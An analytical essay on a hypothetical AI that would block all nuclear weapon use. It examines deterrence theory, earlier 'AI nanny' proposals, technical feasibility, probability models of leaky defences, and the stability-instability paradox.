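# An AI that prevents nuclear use, and what would happen to nuclear deterrence

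## Nuclear deterrence and the proposal for an AI that blocks nuclear use

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening a nuclear response. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and all of them rely on that threat to some degree. A blocking AI would be an advanced artificial intelligence whose only task is to stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon. No such AI exists, and nobody knows whether anyone could build one.

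If such an AI existed and worked, it would prevent nuclear war. It would also remove the threat of nuclear retaliation, which many strategists believe has kept the great powers from fighting each other since 1945. Conventional war, meaning war without nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, might therefore become more common. Whether it would, and whether the increase would be bad enough to count against the AI, depends first on how deterrence works.

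### The logic of deterrence

A government considering an attack weighs what it would gain against what it would suffer, and the defender can try to change either. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to do so much damage afterwards that even a successful attack would not be worthwhile. Deterrence by denial means making the attack likely to fail, with fortifications, air defences or a bigger army. Nuclear weapons mostly serve for punishment, but they can also serve for denial, for example by exploding a warhead over an advancing tank column to stop it.

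First use means using a nuclear weapon before the other side has used one, for example to halt a conventional invasion. It might involve a single small weapon on a battlefield. A first strike, by contrast, is a surprise attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they can launch. A second strike is nuclear retaliation with whatever forces survived.

The second strike is what makes deterrence more than a matter of owning bombs. Albert Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, attacked the common view that two nuclear arsenals automatically cancel each other out. A journalist had supposed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombers would first have to live through the attack. Even with the aircraft dispersed and heavily sheltered, he put the chance of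 any one of them surviving at about one in a million. A retaliatory force, on his account, has to clear six hurdles:

- operate safely and affordably in peacetime
- survive the enemy's attack
- make and communicate the decision to retaliate
- reach enemy territory
- get through the enemy's active defences
- destroy the target in spite of shelters and evacuation

The chances of failure at each hurdle compound. If a weapon has a 90 per cent chance of clearing each of the five hurdles that come after the attack begins, and the chances are independent, it has only about a 59 per cent chance of clearing all five. These figures are illustrative and not Wohlstetter's. A blocking AI would need to stop each weapon at only one hurdle, but it is harder to say how many weapons it could miss and still succeed.

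Under mutual assured destruction, two states each have second-strike forces that the other cannot destroy, so neither can start a nuclear war without being ruined by it. Defences can therefore be dangerous. If one side built a perfect missile shield, it could strike without fear of retaliation, and the other side would have reason to act before the shield was finished. A blocking AI resembles a perfect shield that covers every state at once, removing both the temptation to strike first and the possibility of retaliation.

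The United States and Russia are the standard example of nuclear deterrence. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimate that the United States has 400 land-based missiles in service, each with a single warhead. One attacking missile with several independently aimed warheads can knock out missiles in as many as ten silos, so a Russian first strike on the silos might seem to favor Russia. But the United States also has about 970 warheads deployed on submarines. Some of the submarines are in port at any given time, and those at sea are very hard to find. Russia has about 700 warheads deployed on its own submarines. After a first strike by either country, the other could still destroy the attacker's cities, so, according to deterrence theory, neither strikes first. But leaders who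 fear losing their land-based missiles may feel pressure to launch them early in a crisis, and both countries keep missiles on high alert for this reason. A false alarm could then start a nuclear war.

Extended deterrence is a nuclear state's promise to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. This promise is harder to believe than a state's threat to use nuclear weapons in its own defence. An American president who answered an invasion of Estonia with nuclear weapons would risk American cities to defend an ally. The United States tries to make the promise more credible by keeping weapons close to where fighting is likely. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 100 to 120 American nuclear bombs are at bases in five or six European NATO countries. Doubts about the promise have grown during Donald Trump's second term, and in July 2025 Britain and France declared that they could coordinate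 their nuclear forces in Europe's defence.

Extended deterrence has often relied on threats to use nuclear weapons first. During the Cold War, NATO planned to do so if Soviet armies broke through in Germany. Russia now makes a similar threat in its November 2024 doctrine, which allows a nuclear response to conventional aggression that critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus. Kristensen and Korda judge that the new text widened the circumstances in which Russia could use nuclear weapons. These threats matter a great deal for the blocking AI because they are meant to deter conventional war.

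India and Pakistan show the same thing between unequal neighbours. India has the larger army and has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. Pakistan has given no such pledge, and it has built short-range nuclear missiles for use against Indian armoured columns. It is signalling to India that a deep invasion could turn nuclear even if India never fires a nuclear weapon. In May 2025 the two countries fought their most serious armed conflict in decades. India used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani air and missile bases that, according to Kristensen and Korda, probably have nuclear missions. Both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional.

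One can read this episode as evidence that nuclear weapons kept the conflict short, or that they failed to prevent an attack on the bases that house them. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, leans towards the second reading. In SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), he lists the conflict among the events that are "challenging nuclear deterrence logic". On either reading, a complete block would leave Pakistan facing the larger army without its nuclear threat.

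### Arsenals and treaties at the end of 2026

Kristensen and Korda put the world total in January 2026 at about 12,187 warheads, including 9,745 in military stockpiles and available for use. Russia had about 4,400 of those available and the United States 3,700, followed by China (620), France (290), Britain (225), India (190), Pakistan (170), Israel (90) and North Korea (60). About 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert. No treaty now limits the two largest arsenals. New START, the last treaty to do so, held each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). It expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to respect the central limits for one more year, though without verification, according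 to Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Trump turned the offer down and called for a new agreement that would include China, which resists, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. Within hours of the expiry, the United States and Russia restored a high-level military channel that had lapsed in 2021, according to The Moscow Times' *US and Russia Shrug as Landmark Nuclear Treaty Expires* (2026). On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen, repeated the old formula that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. As of December there were still no arms control negotiations among them in any format, according to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

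### Earlier guardians

With diplomacy in this state, a technical guardian has obvious appeal. The idea is at least fifteen years old, though earlier versions gave the guardian much wider duties than blocking nuclear use.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a system somewhat more intelligent than humans that would keep the planet under control while people worked out how to build something smarter still. He developed the idea further in a 2012 journal article. The nanny would have access to worldwide surveillance and command a very large force of robots. Its built-in goals would include helping to abolish disease and scarcity and preventing any technology that threatened its ability to do its job. It would also be strongly inhibited from taking actions that a large majority of humans would oppose, and it would have to hand over control to a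 more intelligent AI within 200 years. The list of goals does not mention nuclear war, and Goertzel's examples of dangerous technology are AI itself, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. He more or less accepted the objection that the plan would require a world government. He wrote that either one party would install the nanny without asking the others, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more closely than they do.

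Nuclear weapons are prominent in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most are harmless or mixed in their effects, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One of his examples is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Another is a world in which the great powers could destroy each other's retaliatory forces in a safe first strike, and so would have strong reasons to try. His remedy is preventive policing good enough to stop any individual or small group, and global governance strong enough to restrain states. For the policing, he sketches a system in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings, and human officers step in when something looks suspicious. Human institutions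 would provide the protection, using AI as a tool. Bostrom describes what safety might require if the hypothesis is true, but does not recommend that anyone build such a system now.

A third proposal, Alexey Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny*, bears more directly on arsenals and is more alarming. Turchin wants a guardian without superhuman general intelligence, because a superintelligent one would bring back the control problem it was meant to solve. He thinks the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower is most likely to build it. He lists several ways such a service might gain the upper hand, including finding all of the enemy's nuclear weapons and the codes to disable them, and planting malicious software in the enemy's nuclear control systems. The superpower could then force its rival to accept inspections. Turchin himself calls the plan dangerous. It amounts to another one-sided shield,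 blocking one side's weapons while leaving the other side's ready to fire.

The blocking AI considered from here on would be neutral between states, and its mandate, the list of things it may prevent, would contain only nuclear use. It would not need to dismantle warheads, and it would not stop tanks, blockades, air raids or biological weapons. The closest current policy proposal is far more modest. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) suggests that nuclear states hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks" in command systems, which would disallow AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. Deterrence would survive because these firebreaks would restrain only machines, and a president could still choose to launch.

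There is a good case for the narrow mandate. It would require people to hand over much less power than Goertzel's nanny would, and it could work without everyone wearing a camera around their neck. But its narrowness also creates a problem. A guardian that ran the planet would presumably stop invasions too, as would the kind of world government Bostrom has in mind. An AI that only blocks nuclear use would remove a threat that may have been preventing invasions, but would have no authority to prevent them itself.

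### The worry in five premises

Stated as an argument, the worry looks like this:

1. The AI can make nuclear use impossible, and states know it.
2. A threat that nobody can carry out deters no one.
3. Nuclear threats have been holding back conventional war between great powers.
4. Nothing else would take their place.
5. The added war would do more harm than the nuclear war that the AI prevents.

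Premises 1 and 2 together imply that nuclear deterrence would end. Both halves of premise 1 are needed. If the AI worked but nobody knew about it, governments would still fear each other's missiles and deterrence would continue. If everybody believed in an AI that did not work, deterrence would be gone but the weapons would still be usable, which is surely the worst combination. Premise 2 is close to a truism if "cannot" is taken literally, but it is much less obvious if the AI merely makes a launch unlikely to succeed.

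Premise 3 is a contested historical claim. If it is false, the end of nuclear deterrence changes little and the AI is almost entirely beneficial. If it is true, the AI removes a restraint on conventional war. War still might not increase, because other restraints might replace the lost one. For example, a state that could no longer threaten nuclear retaliation might build a larger army or find stronger allies. Premise 4 rules out the possibility that such measures would make up for the loss. Anyone who accepts the first four premises should therefore expect conventional wars between great powers to become more frequent, larger, or both.

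"More war" is still some distance from "worse on balance", because the AI has removed nuclear war in the meantime. The gap is easiest to see with a little notation. Let N be the deaths per year that one should expect from nuclear war without the AI, that is, the yearly chance of such a war multiplied by the number it would kill. Let C be the expected yearly deaths from conventional great-power war without the AI, and C* the same quantity with the AI in place. Expected deaths are N + C without the AI and C* with it. The AI makes things worse only if

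C* − C > N.

Premises 1 to 4 establish that C* is larger than C, but they imply nothing about N. Premise 5 is the inequality, and it needs separate support.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on the size of the increase in conventional war. The yearly chance of nuclear war is one in a thousand and such a war would kill 500 million people, so N is 500,000 expected deaths a year. A conventional great-power war would kill 50 million, and the AI raises its yearly chance from 0.2 to 1 per cent. That makes great-power war five times as likely and adds 400,000 expected deaths a year, but the AI still saves 100,000 lives a year on average. If the chance of conventional war rises to 1.5 per cent instead, the first four premises are still true, but the added toll is 650,000 and the AI does more harm than good.

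The calculation is crude. It treats nuclear and conventional war as separate events, although a nuclear war would quite possibly begin as a conventional one. It counts only deaths, so it leaves out the further loss if civilisation never recovered. It also assumes the AI is already in place, so it omits the damage that governments that depend on nuclear weapons might do while trying to stop anyone from building it, which could be considerable.

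## How complete the block must be before deterrence fails

Under premise 1, the AI makes nuclear use impossible and every government knows it. No real AI would be that reliable, and even a small chance that a nuclear weapon would get past it might still deter an invader. The argument therefore depends on how small the AI could make that chance and how small it would have to be for deterrence to fail.

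### Where an AI could stop a nuclear attack

Before launch, an AI could find and disable the weapons, or interrupt leaders' orders to the crews. After launch, it could only intercept the weapons. Each method leaves a gap. An AI that blocked orders would miss crews who can act without them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, gave two examples in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may tell the commander to retaliate if a nuclear strike has destroyed Britain. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if an attack wiped out its leadership. An AI that only intercepted missiles would miss a bomb delivered another way.

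The methods can make up for each other's gaps, though. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on whether AI could overcome nuclear retaliation, argues that a state trying to disarm a rival only needs a missile shield that can handle the missiles its first strike missed, rather than the whole arsenal. An attack on the rival's command system could also give the attacker more time to hunt for them.

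### Whether anyone could build it

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six conditions a state must meet together to disarm a nuclear rival. It must keep the rival from launching on warning, before the first warheads land. It must also find and destroy the rival's submarines, find and destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, and shoot down any missiles that survive. The attacking state's leaders must also be willing to break the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that states have been held back more by expense than by physics, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture.

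His list describes an attacker, and a blocking AI's job would be somewhat different. The AI would not use nuclear weapons, so it would not have to overcome the taboo. But this would make silos harder to destroy, since Pimpale thinks that takes almost a direct hit, ideally with a nuclear warhead. An attacker can also choose one victim and one moment, while the AI would have to cover nine arsenals all the time and stop a single short-range battlefield missile as well as a salvo between continents.

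Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount one side must spend to neutralise each weapon the other side adds. Suppose a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. A rival that spends $1 billion on a thousand more missiles then forces the defender to spend $10 billion, and the defender runs out of money first. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000, while the rival has no comparable AI and still pays $1 million per missile, the defender can stop the same thousand missiles for $100 million.

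These prices are hypothetical, and they require costs to fall further than Pimpale predicts. A tenfold saving would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, which only makes the two sides even. Getting to $100,000 takes a hundredfold saving. As evidence that costs could fall a long way, he cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their budgets on research and development, and another 21 or 22 per cent on sales and administration. Even if AI did all of that work for nothing, the companies would still have to pay the remaining 31 to 51 per cent, which goes on producing and launching the rockets. Some of that is desk work too, and components could also become cheaper. Pimpale's example is the star tracker, which satellites use to work out which way they are pointing, and which can cost over $100,000 but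 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. Still, a hundredfold saving is a lot to expect from automating office jobs.

The example also assumes that one interceptor is enough for one missile. Interceptors in orbit have to be spread around the whole planet, because the defender does not know where the missiles will come from. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that it would take more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18. At $100,000 each, they would cost more than $160 million, while the missile in Pimpale's example costs $1 million. A rival could also overwhelm them by firing many missiles from the same area. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), suggests that robot factories "could churn out thousands of interceptors for each opposing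 missile". That is about the number needed, but building so many would take an industrial explosion, and cheaper engineering alone would not be enough.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are unsure whether even very advanced AI could neutralise nuclear arsenals, partly because the weapons are primitive. The first bombs contained no computers. Missiles now use microprocessors for guidance but could run on 1950s technology, and nobody can directly hack a weapon that is not on a network. Goldstein and Salib allow that the systems for sending launch orders might be more vulnerable. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to disrupt nuclear command, though he sees serious obstacles. The American command network has more than 150 separate systems, and an attacker could not test its malware on another nuclear state's real network, because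 the test might look like the start of a war.

Submarines may be the hardest weapons to block, because the AI would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean to find them. Radar is of little use underwater, the sea distorts sound, and Winter-Levy says that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an AI that found all but one submarine could still fail badly. On land, a government can hide its mobile launchers under netting or build dummies. None of this requires advanced AI, so a country without it could still hide weapons from a country that has it.

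The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), adds that nobody could rehearse a disarming strike. An enormous number of things would have to go right on the first attempt, with no earlier cases to learn from. He also objects to assuming that AI could do anything the laws of physics allow. If AI made missile defence perfect, he writes, a state could smuggle bombs into enemy cities the way traffickers smuggle drugs. He responds to the suggestion that AI would catch all the smugglers too with "That would really be something." By Fearon's account, Edward Geist of RAND goes further and argues that no computer, however good, could combine sensor data well enough to find every weapon. Winter-Levy mentions the same argument but is not sure he would go that far.

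Most of these objections assume that threatened states would have time to react. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that strategic forces change slowly. The United States formally began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031, although some defenses, such as netting, can be put up faster. Winter-Levy accepts that if AI improved faster than governments could adapt, their arsenals would be vulnerable for dangerous periods. He says the US Navy had this kind of advantage in tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, although it never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

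The sceptics have the better argument as long as the state resists the block. Very advanced AI might well neutralise most of a large arsenal, but it is much harder to believe that it could reliably neutralise all of it. However, nearly all the objections are about finding or reaching weapons that a state is trying to protect. If the nuclear states agreed to the block and let the AI into their launch systems, it would not need to search the oceans for submarines. It would still have to deal with any warheads that a government had secretly kept back.

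### How many warheads could get through

Suppose the AI stops most weapons but not all. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) gives the basic formula. If a defence stops each of W warheads with probability K, independently of the others, the chance that it stops them all is K^W, and the average number that get through is W(1 − K).

If the AI had a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each warhead in an attack of 1,000, roughly the number on American submarines, one would get through on average. The chance that none would is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance of stopping all 1,000, the AI would have to miss no more than about one warhead in 100,000. The table gives the chance that nothing gets through for attacks of different sizes.

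| Chance of stopping each warhead | 10 warheads | 100 warheads | 1,000 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

Existing missile defences fall far short of the bottom row of the table. Wilkening reports that designers in the late 1990s hoped for interceptors that would each hit their target 80 to 85 per cent of the time, and that the Patriot interceptors of the 1991 Gulf War apparently managed 9 to 25 per cent, possibly less. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight appendix 8* (2016) describes even a 95 per cent hit rate as very difficult for the American system to achieve with a single shot against long-range missiles. At 95 per cent, with one shot at each of five warheads, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one gets through.

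Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought on how many warheads would have to get through to deter an attack. On the assured-destruction view, which most academics hold, destroying 90 per cent of Russia's nuclear weapons would not help the United States much, because the other 10 per cent would still devastate it. On the damage-limitation view, which has long been American policy, losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and reducing the number is worth a lot of effort. Both views concern wars in which several cities are likely to be destroyed. A good blocking AI would reduce the average number of warheads that get through to one or fewer, so an invader would have to consider the chance of losing anything at all.

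A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps here. It was written for a nuclear first strike, but it also fits a conventional invasion under the block. Let V be the invader's gain if no warhead gets through, D its loss if one does, π the chance that none does, and I the cost of the attack itself. The invader breaks even when

πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, or V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

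If we leave out I for simplicity and π is 37 per cent, the gain has to be 1.7 times as large as the loss before the invasion is worthwhile. If π is 99 per cent, the gain has to be only about 1 per cent of the loss. Suppose the loss is one major city. In the first case, the invader must want the territory more than it wants to keep the city, and few governments want anything that much. In the second, it must value the territory at only about a hundredth of the city, which is a low threshold for a government already considering a major war. Most of the deterrent effect disappears somewhere between the two corresponding failure rates, one in 1,000 and one in 100,000.

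The calculation assumes that the defender would certainly fire all 1,000 warheads, but many threats of first use involve far fewer. If the AI stopped 99.9 per cent of launches, a defender who fired ten short-range weapons at an advancing army would have only a 1 per cent chance of landing even one. As the block improves, threats of limited first use stop working long before threats of all-out retaliation do. This would weaken Pakistan's deterrent, because its short-range missiles are meant to stop Indian tanks. Pakistan could threaten to launch everything instead, but that threat is harder to believe in response to a conventional attack.

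### When failures come together

Failures might share a cause, although the discussion so far has treated them as independent. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* describes an American intercept test that reportedly failed because of a battery problem. The problem was apparently common to all the interceptors of both types, and it had not shown up in earlier tests under easier conditions. If an AI consisted of many copies of the same software, one mistake might likewise affect every copy at once.

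Two blocks that both stop 99.9 per cent of warheads on average can affect deterrence differently. A leaky block misses one warhead in 1,000 at random. A brittle block works perfectly in 999 attacks out of 1,000 and fails completely in the other one. Against 1,000 warheads, both let through an average of one. With the leaky block, the invader has a 63 per cent chance of being hit at least once, usually by only one or two warheads. With the brittle block, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of being hit by all 1,000. Some leaders would ignore a risk of one in 1,000, so the brittle block would end deterrence for them. Others might refuse to accept any chance of losing the whole country.

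Shared faults also limit the benefit of adding another layer, which is the usual way to improve a defence. Wilkening calculates that two independent layers, each stopping 97 per cent of warheads, would together stop about 99.9 per cent. If 1 per cent of warheads get past both layers for the same reason, perhaps because both mistake them for decoys, the combined figure falls to about 98.9 per cent, and about eleven warheads in a thousand get through instead of about one. Firing more interceptors would not stop these warheads, since the AI would not be aiming at them.

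### What governments believe about the block

An invader has to act on its own estimate of the AI's reliability, which could be badly wrong in either direction. Suppose the AI would stop everything, but the invader thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of failing completely. By the break-even formula, the invasion is worthwhile only if the gain is more than about 5 per cent of the loss of the whole country. Most territory is not worth that, so the doubt would preserve a good deal of deterrence while the AI prevented any nuclear explosion. A government might therefore be tempted to keep a working block secret. But this deterrence could end suddenly if somebody tried to launch and failed, because the doubt would fade and countries with larger armies would have much less to fear.

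Suppose the invader is wrongly certain that the AI works, and attacks without fear of nuclear retaliation. The defender starts to lose, and its leaders order a launch because they have little to lose by trying. The weapons work, and the invader suffers nuclear retaliation.

The defender's beliefs also matter. A defender who trusted the AI would have good reason to build a larger army in advance and might never try to launch. The worst case is therefore a faulty block that the invader trusts and the defender does not.

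It would be hard for governments to find out who was right. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system could locate all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might not believe it, or might not be sure enough to act, because nobody could test the capability in advance. A blocking AI would be somewhat easier to test, since it could stop practice missiles in front of foreign observers, but ruling out a rare failure takes a great many tests. To be 95 per cent confident that the AI misses fewer than one missile in 1,000, observers would need to see about 3,000 successes in a row. For one in 100,000, they would need to see about 300,000, which is more than anyone would realistically fire. Tests with single missiles also would not show how the AI would cope with a thousand at once, or whether it had a shared fault like the one in the battery.

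Uncertainty might therefore preserve deterrence for years after the AI was working, but it would not necessarily keep the peace. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that fear of a disarming first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear were unjustified. A government that thought it was about to lose the ability to use its nuclear weapons could react in the same way.

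### Blocking everyone or disarming a rival

Pimpale, Goldstein and Salib, and Fearon all consider whether AI could give one state an advantage over its nuclear rivals. A neutral blocking AI might use much of the same technology, but with a very different political result. If one state could disarm the others, that state could still make nuclear threats. Goldstein and Salib suggest that it might demand tribute from other countries or annex large parts of the world. Winter-Levy is less sure, and points out that the United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union but did not act on the advantage. That is one case, though, and another government might behave differently.

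Under an impartial block, nobody could make a credible nuclear threat, and conventional strength would matter much more. Fearon compares conventional conflict to a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side tends to win. He compares conflict between nuclear states to an auction in which they bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 2 per cent of China's, but it can deter an invasion because it has nuclear weapons. Under a complete block, it would need a powerful ally to do so.

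AI could also make one country much stronger in conventional war without affecting anyone's nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib expect that such a country could win proxy wars fairly easily but might still refrain from invading states with working nuclear arsenals. Power would shift greatly, but nuclear deterrence would survive. Predictions that AI will be militarily decisive therefore do not show that it could block nuclear use.

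Outsiders might find it difficult to tell whether the AI blocks every state or leaves one able to launch. If its builders had secretly left themselves a way to launch, or one state had found a flaw in the AI and kept quiet about it, rivals might not find out until it was too late.

Even a block that treated every state alike would affect some much more than others, because a small arsenal has fewer chances to get a warhead through. To keep the comparison simple, suppose the AI stops 99.9 per cent of warheads and each state launches everything that Kristensen and Korda count as available to it, though no state could really do so. Russia, with about 4,400 warheads, would have a nearly 99 per cent chance of landing at least one. Pakistan, with 170, would have a 16 per cent chance, and North Korea, with 60, a 6 per cent chance. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly concludes that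 if the United States tried to disarm other countries with AI, the small nuclear powers would be the easiest targets, and China would probably hold out because it has its own AI industry. As the AI improved, Pakistan would lose most of its nuclear protection against India's larger army while Russia and the United States could still deter each other.

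## The stability-instability paradox when nuclear risk falls to zero

Russia and the United States would lose their nuclear protection too if the AI improved until no warhead could get through. Suppose this happened and every government knew it. Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about how the danger of nuclear war affects the likelihood of conventional war. Their reasoning provides the theory behind premise 3, that nuclear threats have been holding back conventional war between great powers. They mostly compared a higher danger with a lower one, but the same reasoning can be extended to no danger at all.

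### Two claims in one paradox

The stability-instability paradox is the claim that the safer states feel from nuclear war, the freer they are to fight below the nuclear level. If two countries both have secure second-strike forces, neither has much reason to start a nuclear war, and each knows this, so a conventional war between them looks less dangerous. Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, trace the idea to the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart in 1956. It later became associated with Glenn Snyder, who explained the logic in 1965 without using the name. Robert Jervis restated it in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) as the claim that the more stable the military balance is at the level of all-out nuclear war, the less stable it becomes at lower levels of violence.

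During the Cold War, American strategists worried that the Soviet Union would feel safe enough to invade Western Europe. Many of them wanted to make the nuclear balance less stable, although Kroenig and Trager note that they avoided saying so and talked instead about "coupling" a conventional war to a nuclear one. If an AI completely blocked nuclear use, that coupling would be impossible because a conventional war could never become nuclear.

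People use the name "stability-instability paradox" for two different claims. One is that nuclear weapons suppress major war, because a large war between nuclear states could destroy both. The other is that they encourage minor wars, such as border raids and proxy wars, because the victim is afraid to respond with a major one. Krepon's *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia* uses the name for both. He writes that the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly but competed through proxy wars and a succession of crises.

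A block should make major war more likely, because it would remove the danger that restrained it. It would also remove the shield behind which states could carry out minor provocations. Jervis reports in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* that some observers explained Soviet interventions in Africa by arguing that the nuclear stalemate protected Moscow when it sent aid and troops. Under a block, raiding would be safer because a raid could no longer start a nuclear war, but the victim would also be freer to respond with an invasion. The number of minor wars could therefore go up or down.

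The word "stability" adds to the confusion. *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, a chapter from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), notes that there is no common understanding of strategic stability. Kroenig and Trager call a nuclear balance stable when neither side could gain by a first strike. Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, calls it stable when a conventional war is unlikely to turn nuclear. A balance can meet the first definition but not the second, since two countries with secure second-strike forces might still stumble from a conventional war into a nuclear one. A complete block on nuclear use would make the balance perfectly stable in both senses.

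### Threats that leave something to chance

A government whose rival has a secure second strike cannot plausibly threaten an all-out nuclear attack, because carrying out the threat would destroy its own country. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, asks why two such arsenals do not cancel each other out. The economist Thomas Schelling had argued that a leader who would never choose nuclear war can still put pressure on a rival by starting or continuing a conventional war, knowing that events might get out of control. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

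*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) lists several ways a conventional war could turn nuclear without anyone intending it. An early-warning system could give a false alarm, which officers are more likely to believe in wartime. Soldiers could misread a map and attack something the enemy considers vital. One side could bomb the other's communications and accidentally cut leaders off from their nuclear forces. A longer war creates more opportunities for such mistakes.

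Schelling applied the idea to Berlin in a memo that President Kennedy read in July 1961. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's work, he advised that any American use of nuclear weapons there should aim to frighten Soviet leaders with the risk of a larger war, and that destroying the target was incidental. Paul Nitze, a defence official, called this "a mug's game" because if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans twelve, until one side launched a full first strike instead.

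Powell worked out the mathematics of the auction of risk to which Fearon compares nuclear crises. Both sides bear the risk until one of them quits and the other wins. Powell defines a state's resolve, R, as the highest risk of a nuclear strike it would accept in order to win:

R = (w + s) / (w + d)

Here w is the value of winning, s the loss from backing down and d the loss from a nuclear strike. If w is 100, s is 50 and d is 1,000, R is 150/1,100, or about 14 per cent. In practice a state would usually quit well before the risk reached that level, because it does not know how long the other side will hold out. In one of Powell's examples, a state with a resolve of 10 per cent runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent.

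Powell also uses the formula to study missile defence, which lowers d for the country that has it. A perfect defence would lower d to zero and make R 150/100. That is more than 100 per cent, so no nuclear danger could make that country back down. A blocking AI would lower d to zero for both sides, and the auction would end because bids would no longer expose either side to nuclear harm.

Military strength has almost no role in that model. Powell added it in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015). In this version, a state that sends a larger force is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a nuclear war. He found that when extra force adds more nuclear risk, intense fighting becomes less likely and low-level fighting more likely. Under a complete block, extra force would add no nuclear risk. If Powell's result still holds in that case, states would fight fewer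 small wars and more large ones.

Wars might also go on until one side had won more completely. *On Escalation and Deterrence* (de Sola Pool, 1961) argued that the losing side usually decides whether to escalate, and that powerful weapons it has not yet used work like reserves. The winning side often holds back for fear of what the loser might do next. In the Korean War, for example, the United States did not bomb airfields in Manchuria because it believed the Soviet Union would widen the war to save its allies from defeat. The AI's block on nuclear use would take away the loser's most powerful reserve, giving the winner less reason to hold back. The loser could still spread the war to new places or use biological weapons, which the AI would have no authority to prevent.

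### A decision to attack

A hypothetical government is deciding whether to seize territory that it values at 100. It has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and would lose 40 in the war whether or not it won. Its expected gain is 0.7 × 100 − 40 = 30, so it attacks. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that the war turns nuclear and the attacker loses a further 1,000, the expected result falls by 50 to −20, and the government does not attack. A complete block on nuclear use would remove that risk and restore the expected gain of 30.

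Any nuclear risk above 3 per cent would deter this attacker. If the nuclear loss were 10,000, any risk above 0.3 per cent would be enough. A war that is very unlikely to turn nuclear can therefore still be too dangerous to start.

However, only the risk that the attack would add counts. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes the general point, in the context of races to build advanced AI, that a shared catastrophe does not deter anyone if holding back would not avoid it. If a crisis already carried a 3 per cent risk of nuclear war and attacking would raise it to 5 per cent, the attack would add only two percentage points. That would subtract 20 from the gain and leave 10, so the government would attack even without a block.

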